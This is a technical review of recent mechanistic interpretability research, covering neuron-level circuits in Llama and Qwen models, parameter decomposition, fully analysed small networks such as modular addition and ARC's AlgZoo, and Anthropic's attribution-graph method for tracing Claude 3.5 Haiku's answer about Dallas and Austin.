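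An MLP's neurons are its actual intermediate results, so a full list of them leaves out nothing that the MLP does, and nobody has to train a second network to find them. The field gave up on neurons because they seemed impossible to understand. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) concluded that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding". When a rater scored the neurons of a small one-layer model from 0 to 14, the median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. In the same year, an OpenAI project that used a language model to describe neurons found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure.

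Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, reopened the question by asking how many neurons a circuit needs. They used Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with roughly 460,000 neurons, and a standard set of grammar tasks. After "The parents", for instance, the model should prefer "are" to "is". They ranked units by their estimated effect on the difference between the two logits, kept the top ones and mean-ablated the rest. Besides the usual score for the circuit alone, they measured what happens when only the circuit is missing:

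completeness = (model without the circuit − floor) / (full model − floor)

A perfect circuit scores 1 on the usual measure and 0 on this one. Despite its name, this measure covers one behaviour and has little to do with explaining a whole network. About 200 neurons came close to perfect on both measures, as few units as circuits built from SAE entries needed. Arora and colleagues even let the SAE circuits include the reconstruction error, which nobody can interpret, as an extra component.

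Two changes explain the difference from earlier comparisons. Earlier work had mostly tested the MLP's outputs instead of its neurons. Each output is a sum over all the neurons in the layer, so a mechanism that uses a few neurons can look spread across all the outputs. Testing the neurons themselves made circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap with a better way of estimating each unit's effect. For a given input, their method holds the nonlinear parts of the network fixed at their current values, so only sums and multiplications remain.

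Arora and colleagues also traced how the model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their method picked out 257 neurons. They chose 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name other states' capitals. In most of 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state. But changing the "state" group did not change the top answer in the Dallas example, and the other 234 neurons remain unexplained. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Their result shows that a circuit needs about as few neurons as SAE entries, but not that each neuron makes sense.

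Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works at Goodfire, makes the stronger claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). Neurons in modern MLPs can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Cammarata counts each side as a separate "neuron pole". He estimates that in the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Counting poles is reasonable, since the two sides have opposite effects on later layers. But it gives a higher figure than counting whole neurons would, because a neuron with two unrelated jobs, one on each side, counts as two poles with one job each.

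The best-known example that persuaded people of superposition came from Olah and colleagues, who described a car feature spread over dog neurons in InceptionV1. Cammarata now says they misread it. Superposition would require later neurons to recover the car feature from that combination of dog neurons, and none do. To Cammarata's knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit of the right shape. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but when Cammarata retrained the model with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping the data and model size the same, he found that 99–100% of them were. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated ones.

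Cammarata thinks most neurons that still look mixed grew outwards from one idea. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then also to "diy", and eventually to the full phrase "do it yourself", where those two letters are never adjacent. Under superposition, the things a neuron groups together are arbitrary, so a researcher who knows some of them can't guess the rest. If the neuron grew from one idea, a researcher can reconstruct how the grouping developed. The weakness of this account is that it defines "one main job" rather loosely. Cammarata grants that the 90% depends on how far one goes into weak activations and on what counts as one thing, and describes the audits behind it as preliminary.

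Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, avoid some of this vagueness by looking at what a neuron does instead of what activates it. An MLP neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" in response to both John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and John, the author of the fourth Gospel, although the two seem unrelated. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. The meaning of a neuron's output also stayed roughly the same across most layers, which makes it easier to compare neurons in different layers.

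This explains how the older observations and the newer ones can both be right. Neurons do respond to inputs that look unrelated, and a description based only on those inputs will often be poor. Facts are also spread across neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons generally stood for related concepts. Readable neurons also aren't necessarily the best tool. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, though they steered models about as well as trained methods.

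In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether descriptions of neurons predict their activations. AI agents described each neuron studied in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given the description, a language model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easy because random text seldom resembles those passages. In a harder test, much like the one Gao proposed, a model simulated the neuron's activations from the description. For strong activations, the simulated values undid 73% of the reversible damage from ablating the neuron. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons respond to a mix of unrelated things.

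They also found that most activations have little effect on the loss. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a small component called a router sends each token to a few of many separate MLPs, called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations on each token raised the loss by only 2.9%. If that held for all models, a researcher could ignore most neurons most of the time.

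In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need to stay within the same 2.9%. In each family of ordinary, non-expert models, the share of neurons needed falls as the models get bigger, for instance from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3. The number needed still rises, because the larger models have so many more neurons.

| Model family | Range of sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token |
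|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

inneratom-ai also points out that Goodfire's count left out an expert that processes every token. Including it, the Goodfire rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. None of this contradicts Cammarata's claim about what neurons mean, which inneratom-ai has yet to test. But someone who wants to account for everything a large model does on one token may have to deal with hundreds of thousands of neurons, however clean each one is.

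Perhaps superposition exists, but mostly outside the MLP neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream, where compression is much more necessary. In the small model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, for example, the residual stream has 768 dimensions, while the four MLPs that write to it have 12,288 neurons in total. Linsefors adds that superposition everywhere would create too much noise, because the overlaps would keep interfering with each other.

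Even someone who understands every unit in a network can't simply read its weights like a program, because the residual stream is narrow. Multiplying out the weights gives the strength of the connection between any two units, but all the units share the same few dimensions, so even unrelated units can have a large weight between them. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call these interference weights and point out that even a perfect set of features would have them. Anthropic researchers had earlier found many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku between features that were never active together in millions of tokens. A complete account based on neurons would therefore need a way to separate real connections from accidental ones. It would also need other units for attention, since attention heads have no neurons of this kind.

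### Decomposing the weights

Parameter decomposition starts from a network's weights, which determine its computation, instead of from the activations that result. It aims to write the weights as a sum of components that each carry out one small part of the computation. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) lists three conditions. The components must add up to the original weights, as few as possible should be necessary on any one input, and each should be as simple as possible.

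The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, worked on toy models. Each of its components was as large as the whole network, which made it too expensive for anything big. The stochastic version uses much smaller pieces. In the simplest kind of weight matrix, *uvᵀ*, the matrix measures how far the activation points along one direction, *v*, and adds that much of another direction, *u*. Mathematicians call such a matrix rank-one. Every weight matrix *W* is a sum of rank-one pieces:

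W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Here Δ is the part of the matrix that the pieces don't cover, and training keeps it small. There are infinitely many ways to split a matrix like this, so the method uses ablation to choose one. A second network estimates how important each piece is for each token, with a number *g* between 0 and 1. The training procedure then multiplies each piece by a number *m* chosen anywhere between *g* and 1. An essential piece (*g* = 1) stays as it is, while an unimportant one (*g* = 0) may be multiplied by any number from 0 to 1. The network's output should barely change for any combination of these multipliers. At the same time, a penalty pushes the importance values down.

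Because the rule covers every combination of removals, pieces that cancel each other out still count as important. Suppose one piece adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone changes the logit. The rule also excludes a cheat in which one invents a special piece for every training text that produces the right output on its own, and declares everything else unimportant. The cheat would pass a test that always removes all the other pieces together, but it fails when only some are removed, because those that remain make the output wrong.

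Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a whole language model in 2026, using a version they call VPD (adversarial parameter decomposition). Besides trying random combinations, VPD searches for the combination that does the most damage. This resembles the pessimal ablation of Gross and colleagues, but their proofs cover the worst case, which a search can miss. VPD also penalizes how often each piece is important, which encourages it to put unrelated jobs in separate pieces.

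Their model has four layers and 67 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. They split its 24 weight matrices (not counting those that convert tokens to activations and back) into rank-one pieces, about 10,000 of which were used. Processing a token took 205 of them on average. The following results leave out Δ. The last column gives the share of its training that the original model had completed when it had the same loss.

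| Weights in use | Loss | Training recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces partly off, at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with some importance | 2.94 | 12% |

Together, the pieces perform almost as well as the original model, but using only those that supposedly matter for a given token makes performance considerably worse. Bushnaq and colleagues note that this result still compares well with the 10% for an SAE in a single layer of GPT-4, though they caution that the models differ. The table also gives some idea of what Goodfire's 2.9% rise in loss could mean. In this small model, a 4.8% rise (from 2.71 to 2.84) is equivalent to losing almost three quarters of the training.

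Feature splitting seems to be largely gone in VPD. When Bushnaq and colleagues allowed eight times as many pieces, the number in regular use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. VPD also lost less performance than transcoders with the same number of active units. That advantage disappeared when both methods had the same training objective, but the transcoders then did well mainly on that objective.

The most useful result may be on attention, where neither neurons nor SAEs have worked very well. Like many language models, this one has a head that mostly attends to the previous token, and researchers would normally treat that head as the mechanism. VPD found a pair of pieces that produces previous-token attention across several heads. Removing the pair's contribution destroyed attention to recent tokens in every head that had much of it. Both pieces are important on more than 96% of tokens. A discussion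 under *linkpost interpreting language model parameters*, which announced the method, suggests that VPD could also run into difficulty with attention, because if many circuits in a layer are active on every token, ablation on particular inputs gives little reason to separate them.

Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model by hand, changing one piece involved in emoticons so that the model would complete them with an "o". The edit worked but had some side effects. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples did better, and they say they picked an easy case. SAEs don't allow this kind of edit, though, because their dictionary entries are not parts of the original weights.

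Researchers could build a complete account by explaining single texts, combining those explanations into accounts of whole behaviours such as closing brackets, and continuing from there. If one set of pieces explains the model's output on one text and another set explains its output on a second, the two sets together should work for both. This only works if the added pieces don't interfere, and the current decomposition doesn't ensure that. After 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination of "unimportant" pieces, the model's predictions differed from the original by a KL divergence of 0.83, where 0 means identical predictions. After 320 steps, the difference was 40.2. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think perfect robustness is the right goal, since a thorough search can always add up bits of noise from parts the network isn't really using, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

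They also lack a principled measure of how simple a piece is, and they have only begun to study how pieces interact inside the MLP's nonlinear step. Their diagrams show which pieces influenced which others, but nobody could run a diagram in place of the model, as a complete account would have to allow.

In *Thinking in Silico*, Balsam expects that no single tool will be best for the whole network, and suggests subspaces for the residual stream, neurons for the MLPs and parameter decomposition for attention. This combination fits the evidence better than relying on any one of them. Researchers would then have to translate between three kinds of unit whenever a computation passes from one part of the network to another, which happens in every layer of current designs.

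## How fully small networks have been explained

No one has yet fully explained a language model using any of the units in the last section. Some networks are small enough for a researcher to look at every weight, so nobody can blame a failure to explain them on size. The four cases below range from 10 weights to about 124 million, and the bigger networks are not always explained less well.

### Modular addition

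Modular addition works like a clock, on which 9 plus 5 is 2. In 2023, Nanda, Chan and colleagues reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers from 0 to 112 and outputs the remainder after division by 113. It has four attention heads, 512 MLP neurons and roughly 227,000 weights. Its training data included only 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, but the network learned to get nearly all the others right, so it can't simply have memorized the answers.

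The network turns each number into an angle. For a modulus *p* and a whole-number frequency *k*, the number *a* becomes the angle 2πka/p, which the network stores as a sine and a cosine. The attention heads and the MLP then combine the angles α and β of the two numbers, following a rule from school trigonometry (and a similar one for the sine):

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

Each possible answer *c* then gets a score, which the network adds up over several frequencies:

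score(c) = cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only at a whole number of turns, so the right remainder always scores highest. Take 5 + 4 with a modulus of 7, where the right answer is 2:

| Possible answer | k = 1 | k = 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With *k* = 1 alone, the right answer leads by only 0.38. Adding *k* = 2 increases the lead to 1.60, because the wrong answers that score high at one frequency score low at the other. With a modulus of 113, a single frequency would give a lead of about 0.0015, and the network uses five frequencies.

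Few explanations of a trained network have done as well as this one. A formula with only those five cosines accounted for about 95% of the variation in the logits. When Nanda and colleagues removed everything else from the logits, the network's predictions improved, which suggests the rest was mostly noise.

Later work showed that the explanation doesn't cover every network that learns the task. Zhong, Liu and colleagues found in 2023 that networks with a slightly different design use another algorithm, which they called the pizza, instead of the original one, the clock. The pizza algorithm averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. The direction of the average can be used to work out the sum, but its length shrinks as the points get further apart and reaches zero when they are opposite. A pizza network's confidence therefore varies from sum to sum, unlike a clock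 network's. Some networks ran several copies of these algorithms in parallel.

The original account also barely explained how the MLP, which can't multiply, produces the products in the formula. In 2024, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues showed that in pizza networks the neurons together approximate an integral, with each neuron contributing one thin rectangle under a curve.

Researchers also had to correct explanations of networks trained on related tasks, such as working out the combined effect of two shuffles of five objects. Two groups proposed different explanations of networks that do this. In 2024, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues tried to turn both into compact proofs but couldn't get a useful bound on accuracy from either. They then used their own, fuller explanation to prove at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained, in about a third of the time it takes to check every input.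 After several papers, more than half of the networks still had no such guarantee, even though they had only one hidden layer and mathematicians understand the task perfectly.

### The indirect-object circuit

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers, 144 attention heads and about 124 million weights. Wang and colleagues' circuit for completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" uses 26 of these heads. Some detect that "John" has appeared before. Others carry this information to the last token, where it leads a third group, the "name movers", to attend to "Mary" rather than "John" and copy that name to the output.

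Some heads in the circuit don't fit this explanation. A few "negative name movers" make the right answer less likely, and they aren't needed to explain why the model succeeds. Several "backup name movers" cause the self-repair that Wang and colleagues saw.

Wang and colleagues ablated attention heads but left all the MLPs running, so the circuit's score of 87% doesn't measure what the MLPs contribute. Leo Gao also notes in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that the explanation doesn't cover the MLPs, and that the circuit consists of more than two dozen entire heads with 64 channels each. (A channel is one entry in the lists of numbers a head works with.) The heads have 1,664 channels in total, and each group of heads is explained in about a sentence.

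Wang and colleagues also tested whether the circuit was missing anything by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and comparing the results. When they chose heads at random, the two usually behaved alike. But when they searched for the worst case, they found groups of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the model very differently, so the model must contain relevant parts that the circuit lacks.

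The circuit's 26 heads contain about 5 million weights, 4% of the model, and the circuit describes only what they do when a sentence has two names and repeats one of them.

### Weight-sparse transformers

Researchers can train networks that are less tangled than ordinary ones. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) forced most of a transformer's weights to be zero. A neuron with few connections can't easily spread a concept over many places or take part in many unrelated computations.

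Training starts with an ordinary network. After every step, the procedure keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The share it keeps shrinks over the first half of training, and in the sparsest networks about one weight in 1,000 survives. The procedure also sets three quarters of the activations to zero in most places in the network. The models, most of them eight layers deep, learned to predict Python code.

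To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they pruned the model to the smallest set of nodes that could do it to a fixed standard, mean-ablating all the others. A node is one neuron, one attention channel, or one entry that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. The resulting circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as circuits from ordinary ("dense") models that predicted text equally well. Ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

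The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron in the first MLP is positive at any opening quotation mark. Another is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to locate the opening mark and the second's to copy the mark's type to the last token. This account is much more detailed than that of the indirect-object circuit, because it goes down to individual weights and includes the MLP.

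Gao and colleagues tested a prediction from their explanation of how a model closes nested lists. The model must choose between "]" and "]]". One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head outputs "]]" if the average is high enough. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but in 40 tokens they give 0.05, less than a single bracket in 10. The model should therefore close long nested lists with "]" instead of "]]", and it did, even with the whole network intact. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. This is better evidence than a high ablation score, because an explanation that only fitted the original prompts would be unlikely to predict errors on longer ones.

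Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability, partly because current chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers and gain little when most of the entries are scattered zeros. Making a model sparser also makes its predictions worse, although a wider model with the same number of nonzero weights predicts better and is easier to interpret. Gao and colleagues haven't managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the best dense ones.

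Some of the circuits are also less clean than the one for quotation marks. Gao and colleagues spent about a researcher-day on each of three circuits, which they picked because they looked simple. The four main parts of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 such connections, and they doubt that anyone could trace that circuit without prompts designed for the task. On harder tasks, concepts were still partly spread over several nodes.

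### Doubts about the sparse circuits

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained two-layer models on simple stories to test whether circuits found in this way are faithful. Drori confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, which also look interpretable, but found that the circuits often didn't match what the models were doing.

One test checked whether pruning could find a circuit for a nonsensical task, which was to continue "when rita went to the woods," with "when", and the same sentence about a boy with "is". No model would learn this from stories, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version, which calls for "she" or "he", needed about 10 nodes. So when pruning finds a circuit for a real task, the model may not actually use that mechanism.

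Drori then compared nodes before and after pruning. In one model, a head attended to the name to predict the pronoun. In the circuit, the same head attended equally to every token, which still worked because the remaining channels were almost inactive except at names. Another node was positive for male names in the full model but negative for female names in the circuit.

The most worrying result is that pruned circuits can fail on new inputs where the full model usually succeeds. Drori used a simplified version of the indirect-object task, with prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the answer is "him". In the prompts used for pruning, the two people always had opposite genders. A circuit could therefore answer by finding the first person's gender, which is the correct method, or by the shortcut of outputting the opposite of the second person's. When both people had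 the same gender, the full model still got 81% right, but many of the circuits got almost everything wrong, so they must have used the shortcut. Which method a circuit used depended on the random starting point of the search.

Some of this may be due to Drori's choice of zero ablation, which gave smaller circuits than the mean ablation that Gao and colleagues used. Drori now suspects that mean ablation would have been more faithful, though it needed around 100 nodes just to match a pronoun to a name. Normalization also causes problems because it magnifies whatever remains after pruning, so a few nodes can do what originally took many. Preventing this made circuits generalize better in one model and worse in another.

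Drori's results are stronger evidence against the pruning method than against sparse training. The circuits are small because the search rewards small size. A commenter on the post suggests letting an adversary choose which of the discarded nodes to ablate, much as VPD does with pieces of weight matrices. Nobody knows yet whether sparse models would keep their sixteenfold advantage under that test.

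Another way to avoid the problem is not to choose a task at all. Leo Gao concedes in the essay that neurons and connections picked at random from the whole model are "generally not nearly as interpretable" as those in the selected circuits. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, put numbers on the difference for single weights. They removed one weight at a time from the MLPs, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters. To test a rule, they switched the weight on only where the rule applied:

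recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight on only where the rule applies − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

They calculated the same quantity with the weight on everywhere *except* where the rule applies. A good rule scores near 1 on the first measure and near 0 on the second. For instance, one weight matters at the words "import" and "from". Switching it on only at those words recovered 100% of its effect, and switching it on everywhere else recovered none.

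In Gao and colleagues' sparse model, 15% of the nonzero weights reliably passed on text that the language model hadn't seen, as did 9.6% in Drori's, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. So sparse training makes weights far easier to describe, but most of them still have no rule that works. The true share could be higher, since the rules were short programs that mostly looked at one or two neighbouring tokens and couldn't refer to meaning. But a rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it does.

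Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that the great majority of weights in these models are explained if zero weights count as explained. This is true but doesn't mean much, because about 99% of the weights are zero and do nothing.

### AlgZoo

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, thinks the field has spent too much effort on partly understanding huge models and too little on fully understanding slightly complex ones. In January 2026, it published *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, trained on four families of simple algorithmic tasks. ARC has spent by far the most time on one family, whose task is to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. The networks in this family are recurrent, which means they read one number at a time and update the same few neurons after each.

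| Weights | Length of sequence | Accuracy | ARC's own verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | about 99.99% | fully understood |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | more or less understood |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | not understood |

The smallest network has two neurons, *u* and *v*. Its weights roughly follow a pattern that ARC also built by hand in an exact form. After the first number, *x*, the hand-built version has *u* = ReLU(x) and *v* = ReLU(−x), so *u* − *v* = *x*. When the second number, *y*, arrives, the neurons become

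u = ReLU(y − x), v = ReLU(x − y)

For 3 followed by 5, this gives *u* = 2 and *v* = 0. The first position's score is *u* − *v* and the second's is *v* − *u*, so the first position scores higher, which is correct because 3 is the second-largest number. The hand-built version is always right. In the trained version, some weights that should balance exactly are off by about one part in 2,000, and it gets roughly one pair in 13,000 wrong.

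ARC went beyond describing the algorithm. By its definition, an explanation must yield an estimate of the network's accuracy from the weights, without running the network on examples. One of ARC's two ways of judging such an estimate is to compare it with random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. This standard is hard to meet, because 10,000 random sequences are enough to measure an accuracy of 95.3% to within about 0.2 percentage points.

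ARC's other standard, surprise accounting, is stricter, and ARC uses it to define full understanding. It counts, in bits, every surprising fact that the explanation takes from the weights, plus whatever is still surprising about the network's accuracy given the explanation. A yes-or-no fact counts as one bit. For the 10-weight network, ARC checked the signs of all the weights and the sizes of four (14 bits), made four comparisons (4 bits) and confirmed two near-exact balances (22 bits). For full understanding, the total should not exceed the amount of selection that training applied to the weights, and ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly meets that limit. A case-by-case explanation of a large network would fail, since the number of cases grows exponentially with sequence length and would soon exceed the information in the weights.

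The 32-weight network already has too many cases for that approach to be satisfactory. ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of cases, and the resulting estimates were about as efficient as sampling.

ARC found meaningful activity in five of the 16 neurons in the 432-weight network. Two together keep track of the largest number so far. The other three compare the newest number with a maximum, and two of these maxima leave out one earlier number. Leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, in which case the new maximum is the second-largest number, so these signals are useful. ARC used the same idea to build a 22-neuron network that is 99% accurate, better than the trained one, but it couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to those in its own design. The trained network's other 11 neurons are mostly densely connected,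 and errors in the approximations grow as one neuron feeds into the next.

ARC challenged others to find a method that estimates this network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does. Readers soon posted partial explanations. *Okay, you successfully nerd-sniped me into interpreting the model :)*, a comment on the announcement, gives a formula for the activations of four neurons in terms of the two largest numbers so far and the time since the largest appeared. The formula fits closely (R² = 0.992), but the commenter only partly understood how the weights produce this behaviour and hadn't looked at most of the other neurons.

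Keane, another reader, found that the network is always right when all the inputs except the two largest are set to zero, so the smaller numbers must cause its mistakes. In Keane's account, the activations follow a spiral over time, and the position on the spiral shows how long ago a number arrived. A smaller correction depends on whether the largest or the second-largest number came first. When someone asked for an estimate of accuracy based on this, Keane worked out which neurons are active at each step, which turns the calculation into sums and multiplications. That describes the network's behaviour in much more detail, but neither reader produced the estimate ARC wanted.

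ARC has since made progress on a related problem. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) describes algorithms that beat sampling on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, in some cases with less than a hundredth of the computation. But these networks have random weights, which are easy to average over. A trained network's weights depend on each other in ways that an estimate has to take into account. ARC has announced a contest to improve these algorithms, with at least $100,000 in prizes, but it also uses random networks.

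### Building interpretable networks and explaining existing ones

The modular-addition network has about 500 times as many weights as the one that defeated ARC, and researchers understand it much better. Its weights repeat one pattern at five frequencies, so a single idea explains thousands of them. In the 432-weight network, five neurons follow a recognizable pattern and the rest have so far needed individual attention. The cost of explaining a weight therefore depends heavily on how often the same structure recurs. (The standards differ too, since ARC demands more than a formula that fits the logits.)

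If few patterns recur in a network, explaining it takes an enormous amount of work. At a rate of one researcher-day for the nine connections in the quotation-mark circuit, ten million connections would take one researcher about 3,000 years. The work would have to be automated, but Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's automated method tries up to 100 rules per weight and still fails for most weights.

ARC points out that large language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, and concludes that understanding these small networks is practically a prerequisite for understanding large ones completely. This isn't quite a proof, because a language model might do the same task in a cleaner way than a network with only 16 neurons. But anyone trying to explain a large model completely can hardly count on every part of it being cleaner than the AlgZoo networks.

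Leo Gao proposes building interpretable networks first and gradually making them more capable. In the essay, he suggests developing better measures of interpretability and training networks to score well on them until researchers have an "interpretable GPT-1", a fully understood counterpart to the language model with about 117 million weights that OpenAI released in 2018. Studying it would teach them how to build an interpretable GPT-2. In their paper, Gao and colleagues hope for a series of such models up to the ability of GPT-3. Gao doesn't see this as a replacement for ordinary training. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, he calls the need to train special models a downside, but accepts it because the resulting circuits are so clean.

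One objection is that an explanation of a sparse model explains only that model. This can be a serious limitation. ARC completely understands the network it built by hand, which outperforms the trained network on the same task, but most of the trained network's neurons remain unexplained.

Gao and colleagues train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one and try to connect the two with "bridges". A bridge before every attention and MLP layer translates each model's activations into the other's. A computation can then start in one model and finish in the other, and training pushes these mixed runs to match the dense model's predictions.

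In one experiment, researchers changed a channel in the sparse model that represents the type of quotation mark from double to single, and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar edit, meant to make the model treat "return True" like "while True" and add a colon, had a weaker effect. Both experiments used a small four-layer dense model. They suggest that a feature in the sparse model can correspond to something the dense model uses, but not that the two models compute it in the same way.

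Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to interpret a whole frontier model by this method, even with bridges. They suggest explaining only a narrow range of its behaviour, such as deception or refusals. The account would be incomplete, but it would describe a model that people use.

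## Tracing mechanisms in large language models

Researchers can't yet explain a large language model as a whole, but they can explain part of what it does on a single prompt. The best-known method is circuit tracing, which Anthropic published in March 2025. It produces an attribution graph, which traces one predicted token back through the features that led to it. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

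### Building a replacement model

The method starts by replacing the model's MLPs with a transcoder, which predicts each MLP's output using a small number of active features. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer, and can add to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones:

f_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D_1→ℓ f_1 + D_2→ℓ f_2 + … + D_ℓ→ℓ f_ℓ

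Here *x_ℓ* is the activation at layer ℓ, *f_ℓ* lists how active that layer's features are, and *ŷ_ℓ* is the predicted MLP output. Training adjusts the weights *E* and *D*. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which an average of 235 are active per token. Its normalized prediction error is 21.7%.

Letting features write to several layers shortens the graphs, because models often strengthen the same information in one layer after another. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen steps, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in the first layer.

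The replacement doesn't work very well on its own, because errors in one layer affect the next. Ameisen and colleagues tested replacements for an 18-layer research model on prompts where the model was right but less than 80% confident. The best replacement predicted the same next token as the original 50% of the time.

To study a particular prompt, researchers therefore correct the replacement. They run the original model, record the difference between each prediction and the MLP's real output, and add it back as a constant. They also freeze the attention patterns (how much each head attends to each token) and the numbers that normalization divides by. The corrected version, called a local replacement model, gives exactly the same output as the original. The corrections would guarantee this match even if the transcoder were useless, so the match is not evidence that the transcoder is good.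 *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the match holds only for the given input, because the corrections are specific to it.

Each correction becomes an error node in the graph. It influences later nodes but has no inputs, so nobody can trace where it came from or say what it means.

The other nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features and the possible outputs. With attention and normalization frozen, the influence of one feature on another is a simple product:

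influence = activation of the earlier feature × weight between the two features

A feature's incoming influences add up to its total input before the threshold. Suppose a feature that promotes "Austin" receives 2.0 from a Texas feature, 1.2 from a feature for naming capitals and 0.8 from an error node. Its total input is 4.0, and the fifth that comes from the error node is unexplained.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of these connections. A pruning algorithm ranks the nodes by their influence on the output along all paths and removes the weakest. With the default settings, this cuts the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the explained behaviour by about 20%.

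### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this by working out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalling the capital of Texas, or it could have memorized a link between Dallas and Austin.

Lindsey and colleagues labelled the features in the graph by reading texts that activate them, and sorted them by hand into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate "say a capital" features. Both of these groups then activate "say Austin". The graph also has a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use both the two-step route and a shortcut.

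They then tested this account on the real model. Suppressing the "Dallas" group weakened the "Texas" group but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named other states' capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital. In the most convincing test, they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, and the model answered "Sacramento".

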